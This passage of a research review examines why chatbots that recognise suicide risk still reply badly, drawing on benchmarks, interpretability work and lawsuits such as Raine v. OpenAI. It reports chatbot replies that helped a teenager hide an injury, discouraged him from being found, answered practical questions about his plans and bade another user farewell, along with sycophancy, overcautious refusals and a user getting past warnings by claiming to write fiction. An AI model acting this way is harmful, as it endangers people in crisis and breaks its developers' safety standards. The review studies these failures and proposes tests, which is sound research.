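| **Crisis** | Put immediate safety first, give crisis resources and connect the person with people they trust. |
| **Elevated** | Validate the person's feelings, ask directly about safety and encourage them to seek support. |
| **Standard** | Respond with empathy and avoid unnecessary crisis measures. |

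The protocol also set out how to structure a reply and told models to offer support rather than clinical assessment or treatment. On its own, it significantly lowered the share of faulty replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection. With the labels added, it did so in all 24, and only 1.9% to 3.3% of the replies to the Reddit posts were still faulty. Inaccurate information also became much rarer. In Llama's replies to those posts, the protocol alone reduced it from 15.6% to 1.5%.

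So most of the improvement didn't require telling the models what a particular post expressed. They may not have already recognised the risk in every post, though, because a protocol about suicidal crises also prompts a model to look for one. In a subset of the Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, Phi-4-mini named the risk in 49.8% of its replies without help and in all of them with the labels and protocol. But the labels alone had not made replies safer, so most of the improvement probably came from the instructions on how to respond.

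The size of the improvement is less certain. Some of the researchers who developed the protocol had also created the list of faults, so its instructions may have matched the scoring criteria. Most of the eight models are small or were already old by 2026, although Gemini 3.8 Flash is recent and also improved. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, a low score doesn't establish that a suicidal person would feel supported or seek help.

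They also traced which internal features influenced 20 inattentive replies from three very small models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, features related to suicide risk activated others related to crisis resources, but a separate pattern for writing supportive letters shaped the reply. In Gemma 2 2B, features related to distress fed into hedging and negation. If these readings are right, the models detected the subject, but other writing patterns determined their replies. The evidence is thin because the sample was small and a language model wrote the feature descriptions.

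### When the conversation continues

A single reply can't show whether a model stays engaged as a person discloses more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) studied this with 43 therapists and trainees in the United States, who played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each of a client's seven messages introduced one more risk factor, such as hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression or a past suicide attempt. After each reply, the participant marked which of five things the reply did. Participants marked 829 replies in total.

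The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek some kind of support. It gave a specific source of help in 41% of its replies and invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14%. Clinicians value such invitations partly because, according to research that Judd and colleagues cite, asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

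As the risk factors accumulated, the odds that the model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% about every two messages, but the model became less likely to invite the client to continue. When a client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated probability of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of what it was when the same disclosure came first.

Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to signs of suicide risk. The model may instead invite less discussion as any conversation goes on. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because each new message also added a risk factor and the study included no ordinary conversations for comparison. The two trends also don't give a conditional gap rate, which would require counting the replies that acknowledged the risk but didn't invite discussion.

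How often the model recognised risk varied with what the user disclosed. In the first message of a conversation, it acknowledged the risk in an estimated 85% of disclosures of past self-injury but only 27% of disclosures of past suicidal thoughts. Only one participant marked each reply and only one model was tested, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

DistressBench includes 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to lead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into bad replies. They succeeded in 18. The model played along with a user in crisis in 15 conversations, encouraged emotional dependence in 10 and reinforced psychotic beliefs in 10. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when the replies began to go wrong or whether the model had recognised the danger by then. The failure rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use because the testers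 were trying to cause failures.

### When the risk goes unrecognised

Other evidence suggests that models often miss the crisis in the first place. Madad (2025), in *InvisibleBench*, tested four models on 17 scripted conversations with people caring for a relative. Some of the signals were direct statements of wanting to die. Others were veiled, such as a carer's remark that she didn't know how much longer she could go on. The paper reports these rates of detection:

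| Model | Direct signals | Veiled signals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 31.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 42.5% | 12.0% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 6.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.2% | 5.3% | 11.8% |

By this measure, even the best model missed more than half of the signals, and every model did worse on the veiled ones. If the rates are accurate, missing signals was a bigger problem for these models than failing to act on the ones they detected.

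However, the rates may not measure detection alone. The scoring scale gives 0 points for missing a direct signal, 1 for detecting it but responding inadequately, and 2 or 3 for a good response. The judge also compared each reply with an ideal one that named a crisis line. A model that recognised a crisis but handled it badly could therefore lose points as if it had partly missed the crisis. Madad used a single judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had not yet compared its scores with human experts' scores. The same developer made both the judge and the best-scoring model.

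Later models do much better on DistressBench, where the median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising distress. The clear exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which met only 20.2%. No model was tested on both benchmarks, so the difference could reflect better models, an easier test or both. Users state their distress openly in 77% of the DistressBench conversations, which probably makes it easier to recognise than in the carers' veiled remarks.

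Incomplete recognition is still common even so. DistressBench has 713 conversations with criteria for both recognition and sources of help. With 25 models and three runs each, that makes 53,475 scored results, which divide as follows:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| **Recognition complete, sources of help complete** | 44.0% |
| **Recognition complete, sources of help incomplete** | 24.0% |
| **Recognition incomplete** | 32.0% |

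Incomplete recognition was thus more common than a gap after complete recognition. Not all of the 32.0% are missed crises. The group could include replies in which the model recognised the distress but not its specific type, or responded sensibly without naming what it had recognised.

A model may also recognise that a message concerns suicide without judging how serious the risk is. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes a study that put 30 hypothetical questions, covering five levels of risk, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and none of the three ever gave a direct answer to a very high-risk one. But the chatbots were about as likely to answer low-, medium- and high-risk questions directly as very low-risk ones. They may have missed the differences in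 risk, or they may have recognised them and changed the content of their answers without becoming less direct.

In *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how models handle mental health crises, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) also call for better detection. They conclude that safety training and other safety engineering are central to whether a model responds reliably, beyond its size or whether it is open. The first version of the study (2025) compared three models on 2,046 messages, too few models to separate these influences with much confidence. Goel and colleagues cite the published study among the evidence that a model can engage with a person and still overlook distress, give inaccurate information or affirm harmful beliefs.

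Separate filters can also respond to the wrong signs. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its attempts. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The same 46 conversations ended with an empty reply at the same points in all three runs, although the model's other replies varied. This suggests that a fixed filter was blocking the final replies. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using Anthropic's own app may never encounter it.

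The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than the older version, 71.6% compared with 69.4%, because it answered more often. It returned an empty final reply in 1.7% of attempts. On the conversations that both versions answered, it scored 72.6% and the older version 74.9%, so its answers met slightly fewer of the clinicians' criteria.

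## What do the documented user crises show was recognised?

DistressBench used conversations that clinicians and testers had made up. Court filings quote some real ones, because several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative died by suicide. Two systems may have detected the danger in these cases: the language model that wrote the replies, and a separate moderation classifier, which scores messages for risk but writes nothing to the user. A flag from the classifier or a reply that names the danger doesn't show that the other system detected it too.

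### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes many of the exchanges. The lawyers chose the excerpts, and no court has tested the allegations at trial.

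By March 2025, according to the complaint, Raine's disclosures were explicit. The table summarises five of the exchanges it quotes.

| Date | What Raine disclosed | Sign of recognition in the reply | What the reply did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 March** | He often fantasised about suicide and had made preparations. | It called this "active suicidal ideation". | It told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. |
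| **24 March** | He had made a second attempt, and he sent a photograph of the injury. | It said it was sorry and that people might notice the injury. | It advised him on how to hide the injury. |
| **27 March** | He had made a third attempt. | It called what he had done "extremely dangerous", even if he felt fine. | It suggested medical attention. |
| **27 March, hours later** | He wanted to leave something in view so that someone would try to stop him. | It spoke of being the first place where someone really saw him. | It asked him not to leave it out. |
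| **11 April** | He sent a photograph of new preparations and asked a practical question about them. | It wrote "I know what you're asking" and recalled the date he had set for his death. | It answered the practical question. |

The last exchange is the clearest evidence that the model recognised the risk and then made it worse, because it did both in the same reply. But the date it recalled was in August, almost four months away, so the model may have recognised that Raine intended to die but not that he was in danger that night. In the first exchange of 27 March, by contrast, the model recognised the danger and gave at least part of the right response. The complaint's criticism is that it only suggested medical attention.

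In another exchange, it is harder to tell what the model had recognised. On 21 March, Raine asked for information about methods. The chatbot offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and said it was there for him if he had personal reasons. When he asked a further question, it gave him crisis resources. After he said he was building a character, it gave him the information.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers say that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past such warnings. His family says the chatbot taught him to do so. If the model believed the story about a character, it no longer recognised the risk when it answered, even though he had told it about his suicidal thoughts less than two weeks earlier.

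### What the classifier recorded

The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with the weekly number rising from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 in April 2025. The system scored 181 of them above 50%, including 23 above 90%. More than half scored 50% or less, and the complaint doesn't include the score that OpenAI would have treated as an emergency.

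According to the complaint, the classifier scored the photograph of 11 April at 0% for self-harm risk, so it missed what the model had evidently understood. The classifier may have scored the image on its own, while the model also had the conversation as context. The family says that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, but it describes only what this would have shown, not a result that OpenAI had.

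The complaint also says that OpenAI's image recognition identified the injuries in Raine's earlier photographs. It gives no classifier scores for those photographs, so the claim may refer only to the chatbot's replies, which described or responded to the injuries.

According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. These counts don't separate encouragement from help, because a reply that refers someone to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

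### What should have followed, and OpenAI's defence

The family alleges that OpenAI could have stopped conversations with Raine but never did. However, ending a conversation was not clearly the right response. According to the complaint, OpenAI's May 2024 guidelines required ChatGPT to give suicidal users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. Under those rules, ChatGPT was right to keep talking but should not have given practical help. Suicide-prevention guidance also recommends staying engaged, so the strongest examples of failure are the replies that helped Raine hide an injury, kept him from being found or answered his practical questions.

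OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also says he broke its terms of use. OpenAI says he told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him suicidal.

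OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

If the model itself wrote the 100 or more referrals, they would support OpenAI's claim that it often responded properly. They would also show that it often recognised the risk, which makes its other replies harder to attribute to a failure to recognise it. Fortune (2025), summarising the family's account, reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

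Neither side's figures give a conditional gap rate, because they don't include a count of the replies in which the model recognised the risk. Dividing the referrals by the 377 flags would not give the rate either, because some referrals may have been made in reply to messages the classifier never flagged.

### Shamblin and a companion chatbot

Zane Shamblin died at 23, and his parents sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Their central claim, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), is that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, quotes an exchange from around four in the morning on the day he died. Shamblin indicated that it was time to end his life. ChatGPT's reply included the words "if this is it" and "rest easy",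 and told him he had done well.

This reply reads as a farewell, which makes little sense unless the model had recognised that he was about to die. There was no technical question or fictional character to distract from the danger. If the quotation is fair, this exchange is at least as clear a sign of recognition as the last one in Raine. But the quotation omits part of the reply, and a single exchange doesn't show whether the chatbot had urged him to get help earlier that night. No classifier record of the conversation is publicly known.

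In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, who had died at 14, sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters. According to Thubron's summary, the suit claims that he had become obsessed with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that by the time the Raines sued, the judge had let most of the Setzer family's claims proceed and had rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The ruling only decided whether the suit could continue, so it did not establish what Setzer had disclosed, whether the chatbot had recognised it or whether a separate filter had reacted.

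A companion chatbot's replies would also be weaker evidence of recognition. A character may express alarm because the story calls for it, and a user's talk of death may be part of the story too. A reply that stepped out of the role or connected the user's words to his real life would be better evidence.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped Raine and Shamblin with ten other cases in one San Francisco proceeding and paused all twelve until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raine family opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. As of December 2026, no court appears to have held a trial or ruled on whether the allegations are true.

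On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also each sued OpenAI (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The attorneys general allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

### What 19 users' chat logs show

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used chat logs supplied by users or their families, so the material did not depend on what lawyers chose to quote. All 19 users had reported psychological harm from chatbots, and all the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and 81.0% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

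The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to label every message for 28 kinds of content, with the three preceding messages as context. They checked 560 of the labels, and 77.9% matched the majority judgment among the researchers. They also reviewed every message Gemini had flagged for thoughts of suicide or self-harm, keeping 69 of 81, and every message flagged for thoughts of violence against others, keeping 82 of 133. The table shows how the chatbots responded, apparently within the next three messages.

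| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledged the feelings** | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| **Discouraged the harm** | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| **Encouraged or facilitated the harm** | 9.9% | 33.3% |

For suicidal thoughts, discouragement includes referring the user to outside help. The 9.9% is only about seven messages. The figure for encouraging violence is less certain, because one passage in the paper gives it as 17%.

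These percentages give a rough range for how often the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after recognising the risk. Suppose they recognised it whenever they acknowledged the feelings or discouraged self-harm. They then recognised it after at least 66.2% of the disclosures, and possibly after all of them. Since they discouraged self-harm after 56.4%, they failed to do so in 15% to 44% of the cases they had recognised. The range is wide because the percentages don't show how often a chatbot did both.

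Acknowledging someone's feelings, however, is weak evidence of recognising a risk. These chatbots summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of all their messages, so when they acknowledged a user's pain, they may only have been summarising as usual. They acknowledged violent feelings almost as often as suicidal ones but discouraged violence much less often. This difference may exist because developers trained them more thoroughly to discourage suicide, or because the chatbots echoed the user's anger without recognising the danger to others.

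Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT's users in general. The reviewers checked only the messages that Gemini had flagged. If Gemini and the chatbots both missed disclosures that used euphemisms, the table overstates how much of the risk the chatbots recognised.

### Long conversations and later changes

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement that the complaint quotes. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement describes a change in the replies but doesn't establish whether the model still detects the risk at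 that point.

The complaint supports the point with OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o. The model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The scores were based on whether the model's answers contained disallowed content, so they don't show whether the model recognised fewer of these requests or behaved worse after recognising them. The family's lawyers nonetheless call the drop a fall in "identifying" such requests. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests.

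OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness in its classifier, which sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Correcting this would require a better classifier rather than better training of the chatbot, and would not by itself change what the chatbot writes.

OpenAI has since made several changes. According to Fortune, it said that GPT-5, released that August, had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance. In September it added parental controls with safety notifications to parents, and Thubron reports that it also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off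 Medication*. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no results. The company also planned to let adult users name a trusted contact who would be notified when the user might need support. It asked readers to reserve judgement on the lawsuits, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

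There is little independent evidence on whether these changes worked. GPT-5 accounted for 11.8% of the conversations Moore and colleagues studied. They still found sycophancy and delusional content in those conversations, but had too little data to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. OpenAI has replaced its models since most of these conversations took place, so findings about the earlier replies may not hold for current ones. Outside researchers also can't examine the activations behind any of the replies, so their only evidence of what the models registered is the wording.

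A more recent lawsuit concerns conversations held partly after GPT-4o's removal. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his parents, Habib asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life on 30 March 2026. They allege that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died, although the chatbot knew his age. They also allege that on the night of his death it helped him schedule a post to appear afterwards. Helping with the post would be evidence of a knowing-doing gap only if the chatbot's replies showed that it understood what the post was for.

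## Are the crisis cases the same phenomenon?

ChatGPT's last replies to Raine and Shamblin resemble the failures in laboratory tests, because the model seems to have understood and then answered as if it had not. Similar replies can have different causes, and five criteria help to tell those causes apart.

| Criterion | What it means if the criterion is not met |
|---|---|
| **Same system:** the system that recognised the risk also wrote the reply. | One system detected the risk and another replied without that information. |
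| **Timing:** the recognition was present when the model produced the reply. | The model had missed the risk or lost track of it. |
| **Ability:** the model could have written a better reply. | The model lacked a skill. |
| **Own judgement:** the model would itself judge that reply better. | The model follows a different standard. |
| **Displacement:** something identifiable outweighed the recognition. | The cause of the failure is unknown. |

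A failure that meets the first two criteria is a knowing-doing gap. The other three help show whether two gaps have the same cause. The next table applies all five criteria to one example of each kind of failure and to four parts of the documented cases, assuming the lawsuits quote the chats fairly.

| Example | Same system | Timing | Ability | Own judgement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
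| **Bandit choice:** Gemma presses the green button | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Unknown |
| **Sycophantic answer:** Llama agrees on hydrogen | Met | Unknown | Met | Met | Met |
| **Compliance after noted harm:** a trace says to refuse, then continues | Met | Met | Met | Met | Unknown |
| **Agent's rule-breaking:** an agent calls the attack out of scope, then continues | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
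| **Benchmark crisis reply:** distress recognised, sources of help incomplete | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Unknown |
| **Raine, 11 April:** practical help after "I know what you're asking" | Met | Met | Met | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Raine, 21 March:** information after a story about a character | Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Met |
| **Raine:** messages that the classifier flagged | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
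| **Shamblin:** the farewell | Met | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these marks are debatable. Gemma fails on its own judgement because it wrote that green had the highest score, and the agent does too because it wrote "We should continue". Llama passes because it chose helium when no user had suggested hydrogen. The benchmark replies fail because models usually preferred their own reply to a clinician's. ChatGPT passes on ability on 11 April because it had given Raine crisis resources three weeks earlier.

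No example meets all five criteria. The replies to Raine on 11 April and to Shamblin are knowing-doing gaps, and so is Gemma's button press, but these cases need not share a cause. The four main readings of the crisis cases differ on which criterion fails.

### Agreement with the user

On the first reading, the model recognised the danger but the user's wishes outweighed it, as in sycophancy. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this link explicitly, discussing Raine's death under the heading of sycophancy and citing the family's lawyer, who argued that the model "leaned into" his suicidal thoughts. Niculescu (2026), in *When the market asks no price*, also discusses deaths alleged in lawsuits alongside laboratory research, and concludes that sycophancy suppresses knowledge the model has. Experiments on factual questions provide mixed evidence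 for this conclusion, since a user's opinion can also change which answer a model retrieves.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a sycophantic chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief. The model describes what happens to the user, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot has registered any danger. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages to the 19 users they studied (their paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). Sycophancy that common can't by itself explain why the chatbots discouraged self-harm after some disclosures and not after others.

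The best evidence for this reading comes from an experiment that varied what the user wanted. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 18 chatbots talk to simulated teenagers in clinician-written scenarios. When a chatbot suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept in one copy and decline in the other. Chatbots failed to discourage emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager declined, but their failure rate across all the safety criteria rose only from 19.9% to 23.7%.

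The researchers also had a model read the reasoning traces that nine of the chatbots produced before replying.

| What the trace contained | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| **The risk went unnoticed** | 66% |
| **Risk noticed, but not every required step planned** | 58% |
| **Risk noticed, and a required step deliberately skipped or delayed** | 68% |
| **Risk noticed and every required step planned** | 14% |

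Noticing a risk made little difference unless a full plan followed. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trace that includes a plan for every step is already close to a finished reply. The figures also cover all kinds of risk, including bad medical advice. The risks that chatbots noticed may also have been easier to handle.

Models deliberately skipped the step in 6% of cases, almost always because the teenager had refused it. In one trace, the stated reason was that the user "explicitly said they don't want to tell anyone". This fits the reading well, though a counsellor might also decide not to repeat an offer that someone has just refused. Such open deference accounts for few of the failures, unless the traces often omit the reason.

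Some crisis failures don't involve agreeing with the user. Judd and colleagues found that a model invited less conversation as signs of risk accumulated, which looks more like withdrawal. Goel and colleagues traced some refusals to a direction in the models' activations that they had built from ordinary harmful requests, none about suicide. Removing that direction from two models nearly eliminated explicit refusals to people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. In those cases, a general tendency to refuse seems to have displaced a supportive reply.

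If agreement is the cause, the remedy is to train models to agree less. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some distressed users valued ChatGPT's validation and said it had helped them manage mental health crises. The training would therefore have to stop a model from endorsing a plan to die without making it dismiss the feelings behind the plan.

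### Risk that is veiled or builds up

On a second reading, the model did not recognise the risk. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* quotes the suicide-prevention expert Shelby Rowe, who said AI lacks the "nuanced understanding" to recognise psychological distress and respond appropriately. If she is right, the model had no knowledge to act against. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that in simulations chatbots often miss risk when the language is indirect or the signs are spread over several messages, as is typical of adolescents, but that almost no research has examined detection in the products people use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point.

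Mock and colleagues' results support this reading too. They repeated the conversations with a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. If the chatbots had recognised those signs and only needed a reminder to act, the prompt should have reduced these failures more.

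When the teenager's first message contained a warning sign, the chatbot's reasoning traces left it out only 1% of the time, but in 30% of cases they mentioned it without treating it as a risk. In those cases the chatbot had noticed the sign but apparently hadn't recognized the danger.

A model may also recognise a risk but misjudge how serious it is. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* describes a study of cases involving veterans in which three chatbots, taken together, rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. One of the three was GPT-4o, the model in the Shamblin lawsuit. Misjudging the severity could explain why ChatGPT recalled the date Raine had set in August but didn't respond as if he were in danger that night.

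The reading that the chatbot failed to detect the risk doesn't fit the plainest exchanges. ChatGPT wrote that Raine had "active suicidal ideation" a month before he died, and Shamblin's last messages were hardly veiled. For cases the reading does fit, the remedy is detection based on the whole conversation. Madad concludes that products need fixed rules for routing users in crisis and shouldn't rely on a language model alone. But such rules also need a trigger, so they would do little when a veiled message goes undetected.

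### A different standard of a good reply

The model may have recognised the danger and still given the kind of reply it had learned to treat as good. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* argues that a chatbot that confirms a user's worst fears "is not failing by the metrics it has been optimized for". When Rein and colleagues asked models why they preferred one reply to another, the models often defended leaving out a source of help.

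Models that grade other models' replies may share the problem. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three such judges with a psychologist. Gemini gave a reply about self-harm top marks for crisis handling and empathy, even though the reply did too little to escalate. The paper argues that none of the three could distinguish sensitivity from sycophancy, because training had rewarded all of them for the same warmth. This explanation is a conjecture, but the result is a reason not to use a model's approval of its own reply as evidence that the reply was good.

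The company's written rules may also have set the wrong standard. According to the Raine complaint, as quoted by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material but only to "take extra care" with requests about suicide. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* attributes the failure to contradictions in these rules, though it treats the family's account as established fact. Even by that account, OpenAI's earlier guidelines told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, so the reply of 11 April broke at least one written standard. The model may have learned a different standard from its training examples.

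The remedy here is to agree on a standard and give it to the model, as Goel and colleagues did with their clinician protocol. The protocol did more than make models more willing to engage. When the researchers restored part of Phi-4-mini's tendency to refuse while it followed the protocol, its refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of its replies were faulty, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. The protocol may have corrected the model's standard or supplied a skill the model lacked.

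### Detection that never reached the conversation

The fourth reading concerns the product. According to Bloomberg, the Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could certainly count such conversations, since *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites the company's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

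*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a similar disconnection in conversations between simulated users and real companion chatbots. In one conversation, a simulated user described planning his death, and a content filter intervened. The conversation then continued, but the chatbot never mentioned a crisis service.

If a classifier detected the danger but the chatbot never received the result, the chatbot had no knowing-doing gap. The company may have had one, in Pfeffer and Sutton's original sense. But counting risky conversations is easier than intervening in them. An estimate of the total can be useful despite many mistakes about individual conversations, whereas a detector that acted on every alert would act mostly on false alarms. OpenAI's classifier also allegedly gave Raine's last photograph a score of 0%, so connecting the classifier to the chatbot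 would not have helped with that message.

People also disagree about what the connection should do. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. That would stop the chatbot from giving instructions, but it would conflict with guidance to stay engaged. Passing the alert to the chatbot would avoid this conflict, but labels alone didn't make replies safer in Goel and colleagues' tests, so the alert would need to include instructions on how to respond.

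### Several failures in one case

The Raine case seems to contain all four. The chatbot may have stopped recognizing the risk on 21 March, after he said he was building a character. On 27 March it may have treated being his confidant as the right kind of support. On 11 April it said that it understood and helped anyway, perhaps because he wanted it to. Meanwhile, the classifier's alerts didn't end any conversation. These failures would need separate repairs, though a court may treat them as one course of conduct.

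In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) list the Raine and Setzer cases among those that people describe as "AI psychosis", but doubt that the label names a single disorder. Schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, for example, may convince someone that the neighbours are spying on them, and the two may call for different treatment. Sycophancy is still central to Nielsen and Osler's account of how chatbots may alter a person's sense of reality.

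Other researchers link crisis replies to a gap between recognition and action. Rein and colleagues call one of their measures the "recognition-action gap", and Goel and colleagues suggest that recognising harmful content and composing a supportive reply may be separate processes. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) found that a specialised prompt made ChatGPT assess risk more often in simulated therapy, but that all the models handled a crisis similarly once they had identified it. These studies support a separation between recognising and responding, but they don't establish any one explanation for it.

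### Logs and replays

Researchers can't decide between the readings from the transcripts alone. They would also need the classifier's score for every message, the time of each score and a record of what each score triggered. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers.

OpenAI could also replay the original conversations with the same version of the model, stop just before a harmful reply and change one thing at a time.

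| Reading | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the user** | Keep the disclosures, but have the user say he would welcome being talked out of it. | The reply improves while the internal signal of risk stays the same. |
| **Undetected risk** | Apply a probe for suicide risk, then state the danger plainly before the last message. | The signal is weak at first, and the reply improves as it strengthens. |
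| **A different standard** | Have the model compare its reply with several better ones, then give it a clinical protocol. | It prefers its own reply, but writes a better one under the protocol. |
| **Unconnected detection** | Match the classifier's alerts with the replies that followed. | Alerts came before the harmful replies and changed nothing. |

For models that write reasoning traces, researchers could adapt a scheme from *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which labels the reasoning and the answer separately. If a model resists the user in its reasoning but agrees in its reply, it gave in late, whereas agreement already present in the reasoning means it gave in earlier.

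Another scheme in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) could help distinguish agreement from withdrawal. It records whether the chatbot still tells the user to move away from anything dangerous, asks the user to stay in contact, or expresses its own concern. A chatbot that stays warm but drops the safety advice may be deferring to the user, while one that drops both the warmth and the advice is probably withdrawing.

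Each replay would have to run many times, because a model can answer the same message differently from one run to the next.
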